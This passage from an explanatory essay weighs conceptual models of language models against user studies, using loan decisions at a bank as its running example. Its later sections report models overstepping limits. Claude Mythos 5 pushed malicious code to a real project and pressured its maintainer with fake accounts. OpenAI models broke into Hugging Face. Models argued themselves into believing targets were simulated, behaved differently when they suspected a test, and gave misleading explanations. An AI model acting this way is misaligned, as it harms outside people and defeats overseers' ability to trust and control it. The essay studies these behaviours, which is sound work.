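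A model can mislead in this way without bad intentions. If the bank trains it to reduce complaints, and the conversation reveals that an applicant is embarrassed about changing jobs, it may cite an unstable work history whatever the real reason was. The more accurately the model represents the applicant, the more easily it can produce a false reason that the applicant will accept.

Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers can see but the model may not expect. This could expose some contradictions, but the bread experiment shows that the answers can mislead, because after an intervention a model can give a fluent, sincere-looking reason for something it never chose to do.

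The bank could take the simpler precaution of letting the model adapt the order and wording of an explanation to the applicant, but not the reasons. It could check this by giving the model the same refused application several times, with a different invented applicant asking about it each time. One might worry about work history, another about age, and a third might have no particular worry. If the stated reason changes to match the worry, the model is explaining the applicant's beliefs and not its own decision. Whoever tests what applicants have learned should also choose the test cases without the model's help, because the model could otherwise avoid every case that would reveal a mistake in what they learned.

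## Which conceptual model of a language model predicts its behaviour?

The bank can test a language model's letters one at a time, but it can't test every application. Officers therefore need a general idea of how the model behaves to decide which tasks to give it and which answers to check. Designers of older machines could supply one. Hoefer points out in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (2025) that designers used to know the whole system and tried to build an interface that helped users learn how it worked. Someone who builds a product on a language model can't give users a complete account of it, because many developers keep the training data secret and nobody can follow all of the network's calculations.

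It is also harder for users to work out for themselves how a language model will behave, because the same request can produce different answers, conversation encourages people to think of the system as a person, and the developer can replace the model without changing the interface.

### Habits from other machines

Hoefer watched people cope with this in TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of someone's day into entries. The study compared three versions (manual, voice only, and both combined) with eighteen participants, who thought aloud as they worked. The language model handled long stories well, even when events came out of order, but some participants dictated one event at a time, such as "9 am ate breakfast". One of them felt rushed because Siri prompts people who pause for a few seconds. Another knew Zoom's automatic transcripts and assumed that TellTime also required people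 to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience were more willing to experiment.

Hoefer used a small convenience sample and inferred people's mental models from their comments, so the study can only suggest that earlier machines shaped these habits. Norman's calculator users also carried a habit from one machine to another, but it only made them press a few extra keys. The consequences are worse in TellTime, because people who speak in clipped sentences may never discover that they don't have to. Hoefer cites research on users of Siri and Alexa who learned early what the assistants couldn't do and didn't test those limits again after the assistants improved.

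Hoefer suggests practice areas with examples that contradict the old habit. An officer who is used to XGBoost may expect the same application to get the same decision every time. Running one application through the language model ten times would test that expectation in a few minutes.

The other familiar comparison is with a colleague. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026), a review of research on working with AI, argues that neither comparison fits, because language models are less predictable than machines and have different strengths and weaknesses from people. It describes a study in which consultants using GPT-4 did better on tasks within the model's abilities and worse on tasks outside them. Knowledge of such weaknesses also goes out of date quickly. The review lists a score below 2% on a test of advanced mathematics, from models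 released in 2024, but by November 2026 researchers could cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move.

### From one answer to the next

Most people learn what a language model can do by trying it on a few questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of what people infer from a model's answer to a single question. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including arithmetic, law and moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers modelled participants' responses and found that a wrong answer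 was more likely than a right one to change the estimate.

These inferences can make a more capable system worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one language model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users notice that the first is limited and give it only arithmetic, but they conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model is right on every question it is given and the second on only two thirds, although the second can answer everything that the first can.

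To look for this effect in real systems, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's judgments and compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models. The predictions fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but GPT-4 came last when mistakes were so serious that a user would want 99% confidence.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the scores differ little. At that threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest score, 0.392. When either model was about to give a wrong answer, people would therefore have put its chance of being right at a little over 60%. This general overconfidence matters much more than the difference between the two models. The models are also old, and people's expectations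 may have become more accurate since.

The wording of answers makes the problem worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their own answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities contained useful information about the models' uncertainty that the usual explanations left out.

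### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Recent language models sometimes get easy questions wrong, although it is natural to expect a system that succeeds at hard tasks to succeed at easy ones, since someone who can do calculus can usually count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The test groups its questions into 136 families of four closely related questions, and a model passes a family only if it answers every question correctly four times out of four. The same five models passed 86% of families on average.

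Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer an original question from each of 315 candidate families. Across 19 kinds of question, those easier for people tended to be harder for the models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

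How the researchers chose the questions may explain part of this reversal. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and a logic puzzle may have to be quite convoluted for a model to fail it, which makes it harder for people too. The figure of −0.64 therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. But even within the final test, how hard people found a question didn't help predict whether models would answer it correctly. Models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that one person had failed.

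Success on a similar question is also weak evidence. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Repeating a question may not expose the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time.

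An officer who has seen the language model explain a difficult tax rule will probably trust it to read a scanned payslip. Reading the payslip is easier for the officer than explaining the rule, but the bank should check the model's reading of the payslip more carefully than its explanation of the rule.

### Four accounts of what a language model is

Lists of strengths and weaknesses go out of date, so researchers have also proposed more general accounts. These are conceptual models in Norman's sense, and each leads to different expectations at the bank:

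| Account | What the language model is | What an officer would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | A program that continues text in likely ways | An unusual application gets the decision that is typical of the common case it resembles |
| Simulator | A program that can produce many characters | Rewriting the instructions in a different style changes how the model treats applicants |
| Trained character | One character that training has shaped | The model behaves similarly across tasks, and a bad habit learned in one task spreads to others |
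| Agent | A system that chooses actions to reach a goal | If a target is hard to meet within the rules, the model looks for a way around them |

The predictor account starts from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict how a text continues. It explains an error that Kelly and colleagues found in 8% of wrong answers. The model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle although someone had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. The standard solution normally follows such a puzzle. But the most likely continuation of an unsolved problem in mathematics is another failed attempt, so someone relying on this account would not expect the progress on Navier–Stokes. People who use the account also tend to underestimate what prediction requires. To predict the worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a model needs some way of multiplying.

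The simulator account treats a language model as something that can play any speaker, rather than as a speaker itself. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to a chatbot, although the character it plays can appear to have them. The account explains why a few words can bring out a strange character. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and the model's later training is unlikely to have rewarded such a goal.

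The simulator account can't predict how differently two simulators will behave when they receive similar text. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same set of 100 simulated hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%.

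### The trained character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that a language model first learns to simulate many characters. They argue that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. On their account, one can predict the effect of training a model on a particular answer to a request by asking what sort of character would give that answer.

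This explains why language models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people, a result that surprised many researchers. The effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

Bayes' rule shows why this might happen. Suppose that a language model starts with these probabilities for what the Assistant is like, and that each kind of character would slip a security flaw into ordinary code at the rate shown:

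| Character | Probability before | Chance of inserting a flaw | Probability after one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 26% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 46% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 29% |

One training example raises the probability of a malicious character from 2% to 29%. But if the user asks for the flaw, all three characters would probably provide it, so the example is almost no evidence of which one the Assistant is. The numbers are invented, and real training makes many small adjustments instead of applying this rule, but the calculation reproduces both findings.

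Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms. This predicts its manner and values better than its abilities. The Assistant might explain a tax rule yet repeatedly miscount mugs in a clear photograph, which no human character would do. They are also unsure whether the character explains all of the model's behaviour. The language model might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. If it has aims of its own, a well-behaved Assistant would be much less reassuring.

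### The agent with a goal

The agent account concerns what a system is trying to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who thought of the models as playing a helpful character would probably not have expected this, but someone who thought of them as pursuing a difficult goal might have.

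The agent account also distinguishes between models that behave alike for different reasons. In the 100 hacking exercises, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described this as out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack. The agent account predicts that GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack if those obstacles disappeared, and Järviniemi and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

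Some behaviour doesn't serve any obvious goal. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*, and that its reasoning got worse when it did. A system that only chose the best actions for winning would have no reason to panic, but a character based on people might. Predicting behaviour from a goal also requires guessing the goal. An officer who thinks the bank's model wants to make accurate decisions will not expect the same behaviour as one who thinks it wants to clear the queue.

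### Using several accounts at once

People may need more than one of these accounts, even though they seem to conflict, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests why. He distinguished three stances people take to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, they use its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they assume it will do what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what would make sense given those.

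Someone playing chess against a computer does best by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and will see an obvious threat. Knowing how its circuits work doesn't help the player choose a move. But if the program freezes whenever a game passes 200 moves, the player needs the design stance to understand why.

Predicting a language model's behaviour from the physics of its chips would be hopeless in practice. The predictor account uses the design stance, treating the training process as the design. The character and agent accounts both use the intentional stance but assume different goals. The simulator account combines the two stances, using the design stance for the program and the intentional stance for the characters it produces. This is why Shanahan (2024) notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that talk of role play lets people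 use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

An officer can therefore switch between accounts without contradiction. The predictor account is a good guide to whether the model will overlook an unusual clause in a standard contract. The character account is better for predicting how it will reply to an angry applicant, and the agent account is better for predicting whether it will bend a rule to meet a deadline.

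However, someone with four accounts can nearly always find one that explains what has already happened. To find out which is useful, the bank should write down what each predicts before it runs a test. For instance, it could give the model a daily target that can't be reached without skipping some checks. The character account predicts that the model, as a conscientious assistant, will report the problem, whereas the agent account predicts that it may skip the checks.

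### Specifications of intended behaviour

Developers also publish their own conceptual models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its language models to behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above those of the business using the model, and the business's rules above the user's requests. The constitution puts more weight on character and judgment, and explains the reasons for its priorities.

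Both are prescriptive. The bank's diagram of its XGBoost system is wrong if it doesn't match the system, but if a language model breaks its specification, the developer will normally try to change the model. Until the model is changed, an officer who uses the specification to predict its behaviour will be mistaken.

Training a language model on a description of its behaviour, such as a specification, can also help to make that description accurate. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

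Two studies from 2025 measured how well models follow these documents. *SpecEval*, by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote requests that forced models to choose between two legitimate values, such as fairness to customers and profit. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec more often when different models gave sharply different answers. Language models that judged the answers agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, so some of the disagreement probably came from the document itself. Where careful readers interpret a specification differently, it can't predict much about a model's behaviour, however well the developers train the model.

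Both studies mostly tested answers to written requests. Long tasks, in which a model takes many unsupervised actions, are a harder test of whether it keeps to its limits.

### Saying that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

AISI's hacking exercises accidentally tested which conceptual model predicts a language model's behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this attempted attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

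During that run, the model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary the model was using to keep track of its long task, from just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a safe simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

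After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run, so the added facts had changed what it said about the attack but not whether it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its behaviour. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

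Asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it often didn't do during the task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. So we can't simply conclude that the models knowingly did what they judged to be wrong.

When Mythos 5 did argue that its target was simulated, its arguments were often poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. In every model, all the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

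The agent account predicts the direction of these errors, because only one of the two conclusions allowed the model to continue. The character account can also explain them, since people also find reasons to believe what suits them, but only after someone has decided what the character wants. Under the predictor account, a question about an attack and a half-finished attack are different texts, so the account gives no reason to expect the same judgment in both, and it doesn't predict which conclusion the arguments will favour.

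These findings come from cybersecurity exercises, and the follow-up experiments were simulated, so the gap may be smaller in other work. Newer Claude models attacked much less in the 100 exercises, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought the task was real.

If the bank asks its language model whether it would be wrong to refuse someone because of their neighbourhood, the model will almost certainly say yes. That answer is poor evidence of how it will decide applications. When the bank tests the model with changed addresses, it should mix those applications into an ordinary day's work, with the usual instructions and targets. The instructions should also state the prohibition, because a model that can infer the rule when asked may not apply it while working.
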